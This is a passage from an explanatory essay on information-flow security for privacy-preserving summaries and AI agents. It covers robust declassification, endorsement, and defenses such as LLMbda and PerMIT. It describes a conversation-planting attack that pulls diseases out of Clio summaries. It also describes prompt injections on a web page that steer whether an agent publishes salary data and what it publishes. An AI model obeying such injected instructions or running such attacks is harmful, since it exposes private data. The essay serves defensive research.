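The researchers ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, mixing 100 invented medical conversations, the targets, with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease. With Claude models running the copy, the attack succeeded for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts alone. A more cautious version of the attack gave an answer for only 17% of targets, but all of those answers were correct.

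The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, it extracted the disease for 2% of targets. Those answers were all correct too, so a few people would have had no protection.

Annamalai and colleagues gave the grading model 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease. It flagged none of them, even when they used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, and more than half received the top score of 5. The grader's explanations were that the summaries contained no names or places, and that age and gender are common information. A reviewer who checks the engineer's calendar for the word "hospital" makes the same mistake.

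### Could the attack work on the real system?

In 2026 Anthropic began letting outsiders use the tool. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations but saw only aggregated results. Anthropic staff read every cluster first, and redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of them in each study. The company also published the clusters.

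Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports a privacy audit by a team at Imperial College London. In two weeks, the team could not identify any user, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially in future studies. The auditors worked from finished clusters, so they did not test what an attacker could do by planting conversations.

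Anthropic judged that attack possible but impractical, because an outsider doesn't know when a study will take place or what it will ask. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, form a cluster, and pass automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a dishonest outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could learn the study's design in advance. They also point to reports of attackers sending Claude enormous numbers of automated conversations.

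The timing of the pilot partly supports their reply. The partnerships began in February and the conversations came from April and May, so a partner who knew the dates would have had time to plant some. But Anthropic has a strong point about sampling. If a study includes one conversation in a thousand, an attacker can compensate by planting a thousand times as many, but the target's own conversation still has only a 0.1% chance of being included. The attack therefore seems a poor way to learn about one particular person. It is a more serious threat to a small system that summarizes all its conversations, such as a company's internal help desk.

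### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

Google researchers have shown in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) that formal privacy guarantees are possible if the model that writes the summary never sees the conversations. Their system groups conversations with a differentially private method and takes a sample from each cluster. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to a second model, which writes the summary as free text.

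Planting conversations can't cancel this protection, because differential privacy limits the effect of each conversation whatever the others contain. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania set up to favor the attacker. With Claude models and *ε* = 25, the attacker's answers were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. An *ε* of 25 is so large that the formal guarantee means almost nothing, but the noise still produced enough false answers to make the attacker unsure. (Peter Kairouz of Google is an author of both papers. That is a reason to want other groups to repeat the comparison, though the attack on Clio stands without it.)

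The protection makes summaries less detailed. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's summaries with those of a simplified Clio on the same conversations. Urania covered 72% of the topics at their weakest privacy setting but only 8% at the strongest, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Coverage of rare subjects is likely to fall most, and those are often the subjects an analyst most wants to discover.

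A larger study suggests that the method can still be useful. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. It reports about 800 clusters, with titles such as "Restaurant Menu Design with Food Images and Pricing". The total *ε* was at most 0.04, so including any one conversation could make a given result at most about 4% more likely, which is very strong protection. Random sampling probably helped, because it left uncertain whether the study used a particular conversation. However, the noise prevented precise comparisons of how people worded their prompts.

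The privacy guarantee in both studies covers each conversation separately, not all of a person's conversations together. For someone with 100 conversations in the Gemini study, the combined *ε* could be as high as 4, meaning their data could make a result up to about 55 times as likely. This matters most for people who keep returning to the same subject, as someone with a long illness might.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these methods, publishes a table instead of free text. It starts with the analysts' questions, such as which symptoms people describe and which tests doctors suggest for them. A model turns the questions into columns, and SHIP sorts the conversations into categories and publishes an artificial table with similar statistics, under differential privacy. Anyone can query the table as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget. On a public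 set of chatbot conversations, SHIP's answers to questions with a definite answer were 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those of the best earlier method. It did poorly on questions about long sequences of topics, and the table may have no column for a subject the analysts didn't ask about at the start.

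## Checking that an attacker cannot steer the release

When the head of HR approves an average, other people may still control the data that goes into it. The contractor exposed one engineer's salary by deleting every other name from the list of engineers, which required no authority over the salaries.

In 2001, Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed robust declassification to rule out this kind of manipulation. It requires that an attacker who interferes with a system learn no more about its secrets than one who only watches. A robust system may still reveal secrets, but it reveals the same ones whatever the attacker does. Whoever approves a release then has to examine only what the system reveals when nobody interferes, which is much easier than imagining every possible attack.

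Myers and colleagues adapted the condition to ordinary programs in 2006 and showed how to check for it automatically. They had in mind programs split across several computers, some of which an attacker may control, but the attacker can also be an ordinary user who types something unexpected.

### Two ways to interfere

Their first example is a program of one line:

if *x* then *y* := declassify(*z*)

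Here *z* is secret, *y* is public, and *x* is either true or false. In the salary case, *z* could be the engineering average, *y* the figure in the public report, and *x* a record of whether the board has approved the report.

An attacker who can change *x* controls whether the release happens, because setting *x* to true makes the company publish the average before the board has approved it.

If *x* is safe but the attacker can change *z*, the attacker can control what the program releases. The attacker copies one engineer's salary into *z* and waits for the board's approval, and the program then publishes that salary instead of the average.

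If the attacker can change neither variable, the release is robust, because nothing else in the program affects it. The code is identical in all three cases, so robustness depends on what the attacker can do as well as on the program. Myers and Liskov's ownership rules would not distinguish the cases, because the attacker never declassifies anything directly.

### The formal definition

Two levels describe the attacker's power, one for the most secret data they can read and one for the most trusted data they can change. Together, these levels divide all data into four groups.

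| Data | Attacker can read it | Attacker can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted | Yes | No | The published report |
| Secret, trusted | No | No | A salary file that only payroll staff edit |
| Public, untrusted | Yes | Yes | The contractor's list of engineers |
| Secret, untrusted | No | Yes | A salary file that an outsider can overwrite |

Myers and colleagues write the trusted program with gaps, called holes, where the attacker may insert code. The inserted code can change untrusted data but can't declassify anything itself. A program *C* is robust if the following holds for every two starting states *s*₁ and *s*₂ and every two attacks *a* and *a*′:

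if *C*[*a*](*s*₁) ≅ *C*[*a*](*s*₂), then *C*[*a*′](*s*₁) ≈ *C*[*a*′](*s*₂)

- *C*[*a*] is the program with the attacker's code *a* in its holes. Doing nothing counts as an attack.
- *s*₁ and *s*₂ are two possible sets of data, such as two salary files.
- ≅ means that both runs finish and look the same to the attacker, who sees every change to public data.
- ≈ means that the runs look the same if both finish.

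In words, if the attacker can't tell two salary files apart using one attack, no other attack may let them do so.

Suppose the company lets a benefits supplier's software update the salary file. The software can overwrite a record or copy one record into another, but it can't read any. Consider two possible files in which the twelve engineers earn $84,000 on average. One engineer, Ana, earns $90,000 in the first and $80,000 in the second, and her colleagues' salaries make up the difference.

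| What the supplier does | Published average, first file | Published average, second file |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $84,000 | $84,000 |
| Copies Ana's salary into all twelve records | $90,000 | $80,000 |

The top row shows that a reader can't distinguish the files if the supplier does nothing. The definition then requires the two figures in the bottom row to match as well. They don't, so the release is not robust.

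If the two files had different averages, the top row would already differ and the definition would require nothing. The definition therefore allows deliberate releases that noninterference forbids. This condition also makes robustness harder to test. Meyers (2019) writes in *Secure Typed Languages* that checking a program's correctness involves one run at a time, while noninterference compares two runs and robust declassification compares four.

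Comparing each attack only with doing nothing would miss some leaks. Myers and colleagues describe a program that loops forever if left alone, but releases a secret if the attacker first sets a variable to 0. Doing nothing gives no finished run to compare with. The definition detects the leak by comparing the attack with another one that sets the variable to −1, which ends the loop without releasing anything.

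### Why the published figure may look normal

The supplier's first attack changes the average to Ana's salary, which someone in payroll might notice. A quieter attack leaves Ana's record alone and sets the other eleven salaries to $84,000. The published average is then $84,500, which looks perfectly plausible, and the supplier can calculate

12 × $84,500 − 11 × $84,000 = $1,014,000 − $924,000 = $90,000

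A minimum group size stops neither attack, because the file still contains twelve records. A program that does the copying itself, as in Sabelfeld and Myers's version, violates delimited release. But if the supplier altered the file before the program started, the program can still satisfy delimited release, because that condition is defined on the file's contents at the start of the program.

Differential privacy protects a salary when the data supplier replaces all the others with known figures, but not when the supplier copies that salary into every record. Suppose a company reports the average salary of its 10,000 employees, with salaries capped at $200,000, an *ε* of 1 and typical noise of $20. If the supplier replaces every salary except Ana's with a known figure, her salary can still shift the average by at most $20, so the noise hides it. If the supplier copies Ana's salary into all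 10,000 records, the average equals her salary, and the report reveals it to within a few tens of dollars because the noise is only large enough to hide one record.

### The typing rule

Nobody can test a program against every attack and every pair of salary files. Myers and colleagues instead check the program's text before it runs, using the labels on its variables. Most of their rules are the usual ones for information flow, but the rule for declassification is stricter. A program may declassify an expression *e* only if

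label(*e*) ∈ *T* and *pc* ∈ *T*

*T* is the set of labels on data that the attacker can't change. The program-counter label, *pc*, is the join of the labels of everything that determined whether the program would reach this point. The first condition requires the released data to be trusted, and the second requires the decision to release it to be trusted.

In the one-line program, the label of *x* becomes part of *pc* inside the "if", and the label of *z* is the label of the released data. The first condition therefore fails if the attacker can change *z*, and the second fails if the attacker can change *x*.

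The rule also blocks the contractor's attack. The untrusted list makes the average untrusted, so the program may not publish it, even though only payroll staff control the salaries. This works even if nobody notices the missing names, but the rule would also block publication if the contractor had sent an honest list.

An earlier set of rules by Zdancewic checked only whether an attacker could influence the decision to release. Myers and colleagues show why this is not enough with a program that uses an untrusted switch to choose between two secrets, stores the chosen one, and then always publishes it. The attacker cannot influence whether the program publishes, but can choose which secret it reveals by setting the switch.

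### What the theorem guarantees

Myers and colleagues prove that every program that passes their check is robust. The proof relies on the fact that changing an untrusted value in such a program never changes a trusted one. Every declassification uses trusted data at a trusted point, so a different attack can't alter what it releases or whether it happens. The usual flow rules stop secrets from leaving by any other route the definition covers.

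The definition limits the attacker's code to data it can both read and change, but the theorem also covers code that copies one unreadable secret over another, as the supplier's software does.

One restriction is that the check forbids holes at points the program reaches only for certain secrets. Suppose the program runs a piece of the supplier's code only if Ana earns more than $85,000. The supplier then learns something about Ana's salary from the fact that the code ran, without any declassification.

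The theorem guarantees that a program that passes the check is robust, but not that every robust program passes. For example, a program that publishes the same average whichever way an untrusted switch is set is robust, but the check rejects it because the switch is part of *pc*. More seriously, the theorem assumes the labels are right. If the company marks the salary file as trusted and forgets that the supplier's software can write to it, the program may pass the check and still reveal Ana's salary.

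### Passwords and card numbers

If a release channel accepts data from an attacker, the attacker can alter its inputs to launder secrets through it. Suppose the attacker gets a login system to store Ana's salary in place of a password, and then tries to log in with "90000". If the login succeeds, Ana earns $90,000. If it fails, the attacker can try another number.

The system has released only whether the guess matched, as designed. Myers and colleagues point out that many security conditions allow a similar attack because they ignore who influenced the data. A condition that only requires secrets to leave through an approved step does not stop an attacker who puts the wrong secret into that step.

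Their typing rule rejects the attack. When a user changes a password, for example, the rule requires both the old and new passwords to come from a trusted source. Applied strictly, it also rejects an ordinary login page, because a stranger chooses the password guess, so a usable login page needs some form of endorsement.

Sabelfeld and Sands's credit card example, in which the attacker picks the four digits that each purchase reveals, shows the same problem with a choice instead of a stored value. If any sixteen digits could form a card number, the number of possibilities falls as follows:

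| Purchases | Attacker picks a new four each time | Shop always shows the last four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| 1 | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| 2 | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| 3 | 10⁴ | 10¹² |
| 4 | 1 | 10¹² |

The robustness test detects after a single purchase that an attacker can choose which card digits the shop reveals. If two cards have the same last four digits but different first four, an attacker who asks for the last four can't tell them apart, while one who asks for the first four can. The shop can fix this by deciding which digits to show and never letting a customer's input change that choice.

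A limit on the total number of digits revealed would also work, but the shop would have to keep a record of every earlier purchase with the card. Fixing the positions needs no such record, and it lets the person who approves the policy see exactly which digits will become public.

### When the parties distrust each other

Who counts as an attacker depends on whose secret is at stake. Suppose a summary combines HR's overtime records with a clinic's illness records to describe the health of employees who worked overtime. If HR lists only one person as having worked overtime, the summary describes that person's health. If the clinic lists only one person as ill, the summary may reveal that person's hours. The clinic and HR therefore each have to treat the other as a possible attacker.

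Chong and Myers extended robustness to such cases by adding writer policies to the decentralized label model. A writer policy lists who its owner believes may have influenced the data. Let *L*₁ be the label before the release and *L*₂ the label after it. For every two principals *p* and *q*, the release must satisfy

if *q* ∈ readers(*p*, *L*₂) and *q* ∉ readers(*p*, *L*₁), then *q* ∉ writers(*p*, *L*₁) and *q* ∉ writers(*p*, *pc*)

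Here readers(*p*, *L*) is the set of principals that *p* believes may read data labeled *L*, and writers(*p*, *L*) is the set that *p* believes may have influenced that data. So if *p* thinks a release will let *q* read something new, *p* must think that *q* influenced neither the data nor the decision to release it.

Under this condition, HR and the clinic can't simply agree to show each other the summary, because each would be reading data it had helped to produce. Someone the clinic trusts would first have to check that HR's file was complete, and someone HR trusts would have to do the same for the clinic's. HR and the clinic could show the summary to an insurer without these checks, provided that the insurer had no influence over either file or the decision to release, and that neither HR nor the clinic could read the summary too.

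The condition places no limit on people who could already read the data. A payroll clerk who edits the salary file can read every salary in it, so the clerk learns nothing new from a published average. In Chong and Myers's auction, the condition protects Alice from Bob replacing her current bid with her bid for the next auction. But she still has to trust the auctioneer, who can already read her bids and controls when each auction begins.

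Checking the condition directly would require proof that Bob is not among those who influenced the data. A program can't prove this in advance, because somebody may later appoint Bob to act for them. Chong and Myers therefore use a test that needs only the names on the labels:

*L*₁ ⊑ *L*₂ ⊔ *R*(*L*₁) and *L*₁ ⊑ *L*₂ ⊔ *R*(*pc*)

*R* turns a list of people who may have influenced the data into a list of permitted readers. A release passes the test only if everyone who is allowed to read the released data, and who may have influenced it or the decision to release it, was already allowed to read the original. Chong and Myers proved that if every release in a program passes, the program is robust no matter which principal is the attacker. They built the rules into Jif, a version of Java with information-flow labels.

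*Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (Cecchetti, 2025) gives a quick test for dangerous data. A label is "compromised" if someone can write to the data but cannot read it. The salary file's label was compromised as soon as the supplier's software could overwrite the file, even if the supplier never did anything wrong.

### An agent that has read an untrusted page

Suppose the payroll manager asks the AI agent to compare the engineers' pay with the market. The agent already has the salary file in its context when it opens a web page of market salaries run by the recruiter. A prompt injection on the page might try to control what the agent releases by telling it to include the lowest engineering salary "for comparison". Another might try to control whether the agent releases anything, without changing the draft's content, by telling it to post the draft immediately.

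Once the agent has read the page, everything it writes and every decision it makes takes the page's untrusted label, even if the page is honest. Under the typing rule, neither the released data nor *pc* is trusted any longer, so the agent may not release anything that depends on the salaries.

The company can still publish its report if it takes both the calculation and the decision away from the agent:

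| Who calculates the average | Who decides to publish it | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, after reading the page | The agent, after reading the page | No |
| The agent, after reading the page | A schedule that the head of HR set | No: the page can affect the figure |
| Payroll software | The agent, after reading the page | No: the page can affect whether it appears |
| Payroll software | A schedule that the head of HR set | Yes |

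The last row assumes that the payroll software uses a trusted salary file and a trusted list of engineers. A separate agent that has never seen the salaries can write the market commentary. Its text may repeat false claims from the page, but it can't reveal anyone's pay.

Limiting how much information passes from the page to the agent doesn't by itself make a release robust. Suppose an isolated model reads the page and tells the agent only "yes" or "no" when asked whether market pay is rising, and the agent publishes the average only if the answer is yes. The recruiter can't put a sentence into the agent's context, but still controls whether the average is published.

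Recent designs for agents apply parts of this reasoning. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a mechanism that gives each action the lowest trust level of any data behind it. The paper notes that the mechanism's precision depends on how the developer labels incoming data. Unless the developer labels the fields of a record separately, one untrusted field makes the whole record untrusted. Restoring trust in a value after checking it remains an open problem, partly because the checker must be outside the language model and resist manipulation.

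In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), anything a model proposes stays untrusted until ordinary trusted code has compared it with a trusted snapshot of the system. The code then issues a narrow value, such as a file path or a time interval, for one field. A correctly formatted value still fails if the policy doesn't allow it. The agent may copy an email into an evidence field, but the text keeps a record of its source, and a later agent that reads it must treat it as untrusted. The paper calls the checking code a declassifier, but the code raises the trust in a value, which is closer to endorsement.

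The one-time releases in *Agent libOS* prevent an attacker from swapping in another salary after approval. But the system doesn't require a trusted plan, so it doesn't claim to stop untrusted data from redirecting the agent. A malicious page could still cause the agent to request a release that nobody wanted. *Agent libOS* describes other systems, such as CaMeL, that take the agent's plan only from trusted input, so a web page can't redirect the agent under those systems' assumptions about the attacker.

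The 2006 theorem applies to small programs in which every variable has a label and a checker can inspect every step, so it doesn't prove that any of these agents is robust. A developer could treat the language model as a hole, assuming that an attacker may control all of its output, and try to prove that the surrounding software is robust. This seems more realistic than trying to prove that the model will ignore malicious instructions.

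### Robustness does not limit what a program reveals

Even a program that always publishes the entire salary file is robust if no attacker can alter the file or stop the publication. Sabelfeld and Sands add that every release is robust when no attacker can interfere at all.

Differencing also works against robust releases, because a reader can compare two published averages without touching the company's data.

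A program therefore needs both robustness and a test of what may be released. The card example shows why the test alone isn't enough. Sabelfeld and Myers call delimited release and robust declassification "orthogonal" in some ways, and recommend combining them. For the salary report, the company would need to show that the program reveals only the approved average, and that no outsider can change the salaries, the list of engineers or the decision to publish.

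### Leaks through whether a program makes progress

The 2006 definition does not account for how long a program takes or whether it ever finishes, which an attacker can exploit. For example, a program might take a number from the attacker, loop forever if the number equals Ana's salary, and otherwise publish the engineering average. If the average never appears, the attacker learns that the guess was right.

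This program counts as robust under the 2006 definition, because ≈ treats a run that never finishes as indistinguishable from any other. In *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011), Askarov and Myers point out that the earlier definitions also count every program that never terminates as robust, even if it leaks secrets while it runs. This is a problem for servers, which are meant to run indefinitely. Askarov and Myers instead define security by what the attacker's influence allows them to learn from the program's visible effects.

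A strict rule against all such leaks would make programming very difficult, because it would forbid either loops that depend on secrets or any public output after such a loop. Bay and Askarov (2020), in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, note that neither ignoring these leaks nor banning them suits systems that mix trusted and untrusted code.

Cecchetti gives the example of a phone app that shows nearby attractions. The app's code uses the phone's exact location to draw the map, but may tell the developer's server only the region. It can hang for several reasons:

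- The phone has a poor signal, which may reveal a little about where it is.
- The server doesn't respond, which reveals nothing about the location.
- The developer has written the code to hang at certain locations, so that the server can work out where the phone is.

The user might reasonably accept the first two but not the third. Banning all progress leaks would rule out the app because of the poor signal, while ignoring those leaks would let the developer track the user.

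Cecchetti's solution, published in May 2025, applies robustness to progress itself. A program may leak some information by stopping, but an attacker must not be able to increase the leak. The definition again compares four runs, with two secrets and two attacks, but it covers every stage of each run instead of only runs that finish. If the attacker can't distinguish the secrets up to some point with one attack, including by whether anything more happens, they must not be able to do so with the other. Cecchetti proved that this condition is equivalent to requiring both robustness for the content a program reveals and robustness for whether it continues.

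To enforce this, the programmer marks where the program may reveal that it has passed a certain step, and a checker accepts a mark only if the labels show that it is safe. An automatic procedure can add the marks, and it finds a safe placement whenever one exists. The theorems have computer-checked proofs. So far the checker works only on a very small language that handles only numbers and leaves out ordinary declassification, so it cannot yet test a whole payroll system.

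AI agents can stop early in many ways, such as by asking for clarification, reporting an error or running out of time. The recruiter's page might tell the agent to abandon the report if any engineer earns more than $150,000, and the recruiter could then infer from a missing report that one does. Cecchetti notes that automatic restarts make such leaks easy to repeat. If the recruiter could target one engineer and change the threshold before each attempt, the missing reports would gradually reveal that engineer's salary. The company can avoid this by having the payroll software publish the average on schedule, whether or not the agent has finished its commentary.

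## When untrusted input may affect a release

Robust declassification rules out even an ordinary login page, because a stranger's guess affects what the page reveals. AI agents have the same problem whenever they answer requests from outside. Suppose a company lets job applicants ask its agent for the average salary in either engineering or design. An applicant's choice then determines which average the agent releases, even though the company intended to allow that choice.

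Myers and colleagues point out that their own condition, robustness, rejects some reasonable programs. In their example, a program sells information and the buyer chooses between two secret items. The program is reasonable because the seller doesn't mind which one the buyer picks, but it isn't robust. They therefore let the program endorse the buyer's choice, so the checker treats any choice as acceptable.

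### Qualified robustness

The weaker guarantee that remains is qualified robustness. It still compares two secrets under two attacks, but it treats every endorsed value as if it could have been anything. Consider two possible salary files that differ only in engineering:

| Department the applicant asks about | Answer from the first file | Answer from the second file |
|---|---|---|
| Design | $52,000 | $52,000 |
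| Engineering | $84,000 | $85,000 |

The program fails the ordinary test because an applicant can distinguish the two files by asking about engineering but not by asking about design. If the program endorses the applicant's choice, the qualified test covers every answer the program might have given, regardless of which department the applicant named. The possible answers are $52,000 or $84,000 for the first file and $52,000 or $85,000 for the second. These sets differ whatever the applicant asks, so the applicant's choice no longer affects the result and the program passes.

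The test still detects other kinds of interference. If the applicant could also copy Ana's salary over her colleagues' salaries, the program would give different answers for two files with identical averages, and so fail the test.

Myers and colleagues also apply endorsement to the game Battleship, in which each player hides ships on a grid and the opponent fires at one square at a time. The program endorses the opponent's move because any square is a legal target. The endorsement covers which square the opponent picks, not how many, so the program still reveals only one square per turn.

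### How careless endorsement reopens the hole

Askarov and Myers describe a service that must not release new data until an embargo ends. The program compares the end of the embargo with the time of the request, but the requester supplies that time and can enter next year's date. If the programmer endorses the date without checking it, any requester can get the data early. The safe version endorses the time only after checking that it is in the past. If a past time falls after the end of the embargo, the embargo must be over.

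An attacker must not control the decision to endorse either. Suppose the agent believes a requester's claim that the board has approved the pay report whenever the requester marks the message "urgent". The requester then controls when the agent trusts the claim. Myers and colleagues' typing rule prevents this by allowing an endorsement only where *pc*, the label on the information that led the program to that point, is trusted.

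Their definition can miss a real leak because it treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything. Suppose a program endorses a number that is always 0 or 1, and releases a secret if the number is above 42. That release can never happen, but the definition allows for it. It therefore counts the secret as something the program reveals anyway, and misses a later line that lets the attacker trigger the same release. The typing rule still rejects this program.

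Askarov and Myers call this treatment of endorsement "somewhat ad-hoc". Their replacement records the values that the program actually endorses and compares only attacks that lead to the same endorsed values. What the program may release therefore depends on exactly what it endorsed. A program that endorses a requester's guess at Ana's salary may also compare that guess with Ben's salary, but one that endorses only the answer to "Does Ana earn more than this?" may not.

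### A login that accepts the password it is checking

None of these rules limits how secret the endorsed data may be. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) shows that an attacker can exploit this omission even when every declassification passes the robustness check.

The first example is a password checker that endorses the user's guess, compares it with the stored password and declassifies the result. The programmer has labeled the guess secret, which allows that variable to hold any secret, including the stored password. Faulty or malicious code elsewhere in the program can therefore pass the stored password to the checker as the guess. The two match, and an attacker who knows nothing about the password gets in.

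The earlier rules allow every step. A password may be copied into a secret variable, the endorsement makes the guess trusted, and the declassification then depends only on trusted data. The endorsement is the mistake, because it treats the guess as something the stranger made up. Labeling the guess public fixes this, because the rules then forbid copying the password into it.

### An auction won by one dollar

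The second example is a sealed-bid auction, run by an auctioneer whom Alice and Bob both trust:

1. Alice bids $500, with a label that lets people read the bid only if she and Bob both agree to release it.
2. The auctioneer endorses her bid, so that she can't change it, and sends it to both of them, still sealed.
3. Bob makes a new sealed bid by adding $1 to Alice's without opening it.
4. The auctioneer endorses Bob's bid.
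5. The auctioneer opens both bids, and Bob wins with $501.

Bob doesn't know Alice's bid when he makes his own. Unlike in Chong and Myers's auction, he doesn't alter it or change the order of the steps. Robust declassification permits step 5 because both bids are trusted by then.

Nonmalleable information flow gets its name from a similar problem in cryptography. Malleable encryption lets someone turn an encrypted message into an encryption of a related message without reading the original.

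The auctioneer can prevent the attack by giving Alice's bid a secrecy label that belongs to her alone. Any bid that Bob builds from hers then carries her label as well as his, and the auctioneer must refuse it. The auctioneer may endorse a bid that carries only Bob's label, since he made it without using Alice's.

### Transparent endorsement

A program can reasonably trust a stranger's password guess because the stranger had to choose it without knowing the password. That reasoning fails if the guess may contain data the stranger can't read. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore allow a program to endorse a value only if everyone who may have influenced it could also have read it. They call this transparent endorsement.

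It is the mirror image of robust declassification. Declassification requires data to be trusted enough, and endorsement requires data to be public enough. Let *L*₁ be the label before the change and *L*₂ the label after it, and write conf and int for the confidentiality and integrity parts of a label. The central conditions are

declassification: conf(*L*₁) ⊑ conf(*L*₂) ⊔ Δ(int(*L*₁ ⊔ *pc*))

endorsement: int(*L*₁) ⊑ int(*L*₂) ⊔ ∇(conf(*L*₁ ⊔ *pc*))

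Δ turns a list of possible writers into a list of readers, as Chong and Myers's *R* does, and ∇ turns a list of readers into a list of possible writers. If only the login system may read the guess, ∇ lists only the login system as a possible writer. A stranger could also have written the guess, so the program is not allowed to endorse it. If anyone may read the guess, ∇ lists everyone as a possible writer, and the condition for endorsing it holds.

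With two levels of secrecy and two of trust, the rules come down to this:

| Data | May a program declassify it? | May a program endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, trusted | Yes | Already trusted |
| Public, untrusted | Already public | Yes |
| Secret, untrusted | No | No |

Under the earlier rules, a program could release secret, untrusted data by endorsing it and then declassifying it. Cecchetti and colleagues proved that their rules always keep such data both secret and untrusted.

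For the company, this means checking outside data before combining it with secrets. A payroll clerk may check and endorse the contractor's list of engineers while it is still a separate, public document. The average that payroll software then calculates is secret but trusted, so the head of HR may declassify it. If the software uses the unchecked list, the average is secret and untrusted, and nobody can fix that by approving the figure. This rule is sensible because someone looking at a figure of $90,000 can't tell that the contractor deleted everyone except Ana from the list, which would make the average her salary.

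The formal definition compares four runs, as robust declassification does, but reverses the roles of secrets and attacks. For secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂ and attacks *a* and *a*′,

if *C*[*a*](*s*₁) ≈ₜ *C*[*a*′](*s*₁), then *C*[*a*](*s*₂) ≈ₜ *C*[*a*′](*s*₂)

where ≈ₜ means that two runs produce the same trusted data. Suppose Bob can either add $1 to Alice's bid or simply bid $501. If Alice bids $500, both methods give $501. If she bids $600, they give $601 and $501. Alice's secret has affected what the auctioneer endorses, so the endorsement isn't transparent. (The full definition also sets aside some inputs that can't make a difference, such as a choice between two identical secrets.)

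Nonmalleable information flow requires declassification to be robust and endorsement to be transparent in the same program. Combining them is difficult because properly endorsed data should be able to affect later releases, and properly released data should be able to affect later endorsements. At each step of the runs, the combined definition therefore tests robustness only between attacks that have produced the same trusted data so far, and transparency only between secrets that have produced the same public data so far. Cecchetti and colleagues proved that every program their type checker accepts meets this condition, and they built the rules into a Haskell library.

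In 2006, Myers and colleagues argued against treating declassification and endorsement as exact opposites, though they considered the question unsettled. The password and auction examples are good evidence for the symmetry. But transparency doesn't show that a value deserves trust. The false request time in the embargo example passes the transparency test because the requester wrote it and can read it, so the program still has to check the time.

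### The LLMbda calculus

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) extends endorsement to programs for AI agents. Its LLMbda calculus is a small programming language that labels every value, as well as the conversation with the language model. The conversation's label becomes stricter as the program sends labeled data to the model. Because the model can write new code while the agent is running, the language checks labels at run time rather than beforehand.

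In one example, an agent replies to an email with a category such as "general" in the subject line. A separate, isolated conversation reads the email and picks the category, so the category is untrusted. Because the email tool accepts only trusted subjects, the program endorses the category before sending the reply. Whoever wrote the original email can influence only which of a few fixed categories appears in the subject.

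The trust level of an endorsed value is

int(result) = int(*pc*) ⊔ int(*target*)

where *target* is the label that the program asks for. If untrusted data led the program to the endorsement, *pc* is untrusted and so is the result. Myers and colleagues' checker rejects such a program before it runs, whereas in LLMbda the program runs but the endorsement has no effect. Suppose the recruiter's web page persuades a model to write code that endorses the recruiter's email address. That code runs under the page's untrusted label, so the address stays untrusted.

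Under this rule, the email program has to endorse a copy of the category first, then test whether the copy is on the approved list, and use the copy only if it passes. If the program instead tests the category first and endorses it only if it passes, the endorsement has no effect because the test reads untrusted data.

An attacker can get around the rule if the program has already endorsed the attacker's text by mistake. Code that a model writes from that text runs as trusted, so its endorsements take effect. Garby and colleagues suggest a stricter version that tags every endorsed value and blocks endorsement of anything that already has the tag. They have not yet stated precisely what this version guarantees.

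The proof that endorsement can't make secrets reach public outputs, whatever untrusted data the attacker supplies, covers a language without declassification. A program that publishes a salary average needs both endorsement and declassification, and the password checker shows how the two can combine to cause harm. The basic LLMbda rule also doesn't require endorsements to be transparent.

Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in the language on simulated banking tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. With endorsement, it completed 36 of 48 runs using the model Qwen3.7-plus and 31 of 48 using MiMo-v2.5. Without endorsement, it completed 30 and 26 runs, respectively. Three of the sixteen tasks required the agent to act on the contents of a file, which it can't do if the file stays untrusted.

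Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against the agent with endorsement. In both cases the user had told the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a text file, which in effect let the file's contents determine the payment. The attacker had replaced those contents with a different payment request. Refusing to endorse anything from the file would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked the payment the user wanted.

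### Checking a value without asking a person

Some endorsements need no human judgment. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A user asks it for a Python package that prints colored text, and it finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. The agent could ask a second language model whether the name is right, but an attacker could post a "name" that contains an argument for approving it.

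Seip and colleagues instead require that the value not influence the standard it must meet. A component with no access to the forum post derives the acceptable answers from trusted sources, and ordinary software then compares the name with them. An attacker can make the check fail but can't get a value of their choice through it. On one benchmark, their agent completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for a stricter design in which the planning model never has access to the screen. No attack succeeded against their agent.

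The method works only if a trusted source already shows roughly what the answer should be. Many releases have no such source, so the agent has to ask a person.

### What a person must see before approving

When an agent asks "May I send this?" and a person agrees, the person endorses the request, making it trusted even though untrusted text may have shaped it. If the message contains secrets, the approval also declassifies them, which may require a different person's authority. For example, the payroll manager can confirm that a request to send the engineering average is genuine, but only the head of HR can release the average.

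Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, treat user confirmation as an endorsement. Their system protects an agent's long-term memory, which may contain text that an attacker planted weeks earlier. The agent can't read outside material until the user confirms it on a screen that shows the exact text, the user's original instruction and the source. They proved that hidden material can affect the agent only through what the screens display and what the user decides:

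if display(run 1) = display(run 2), then behavior(run 1) = behavior(run 2)

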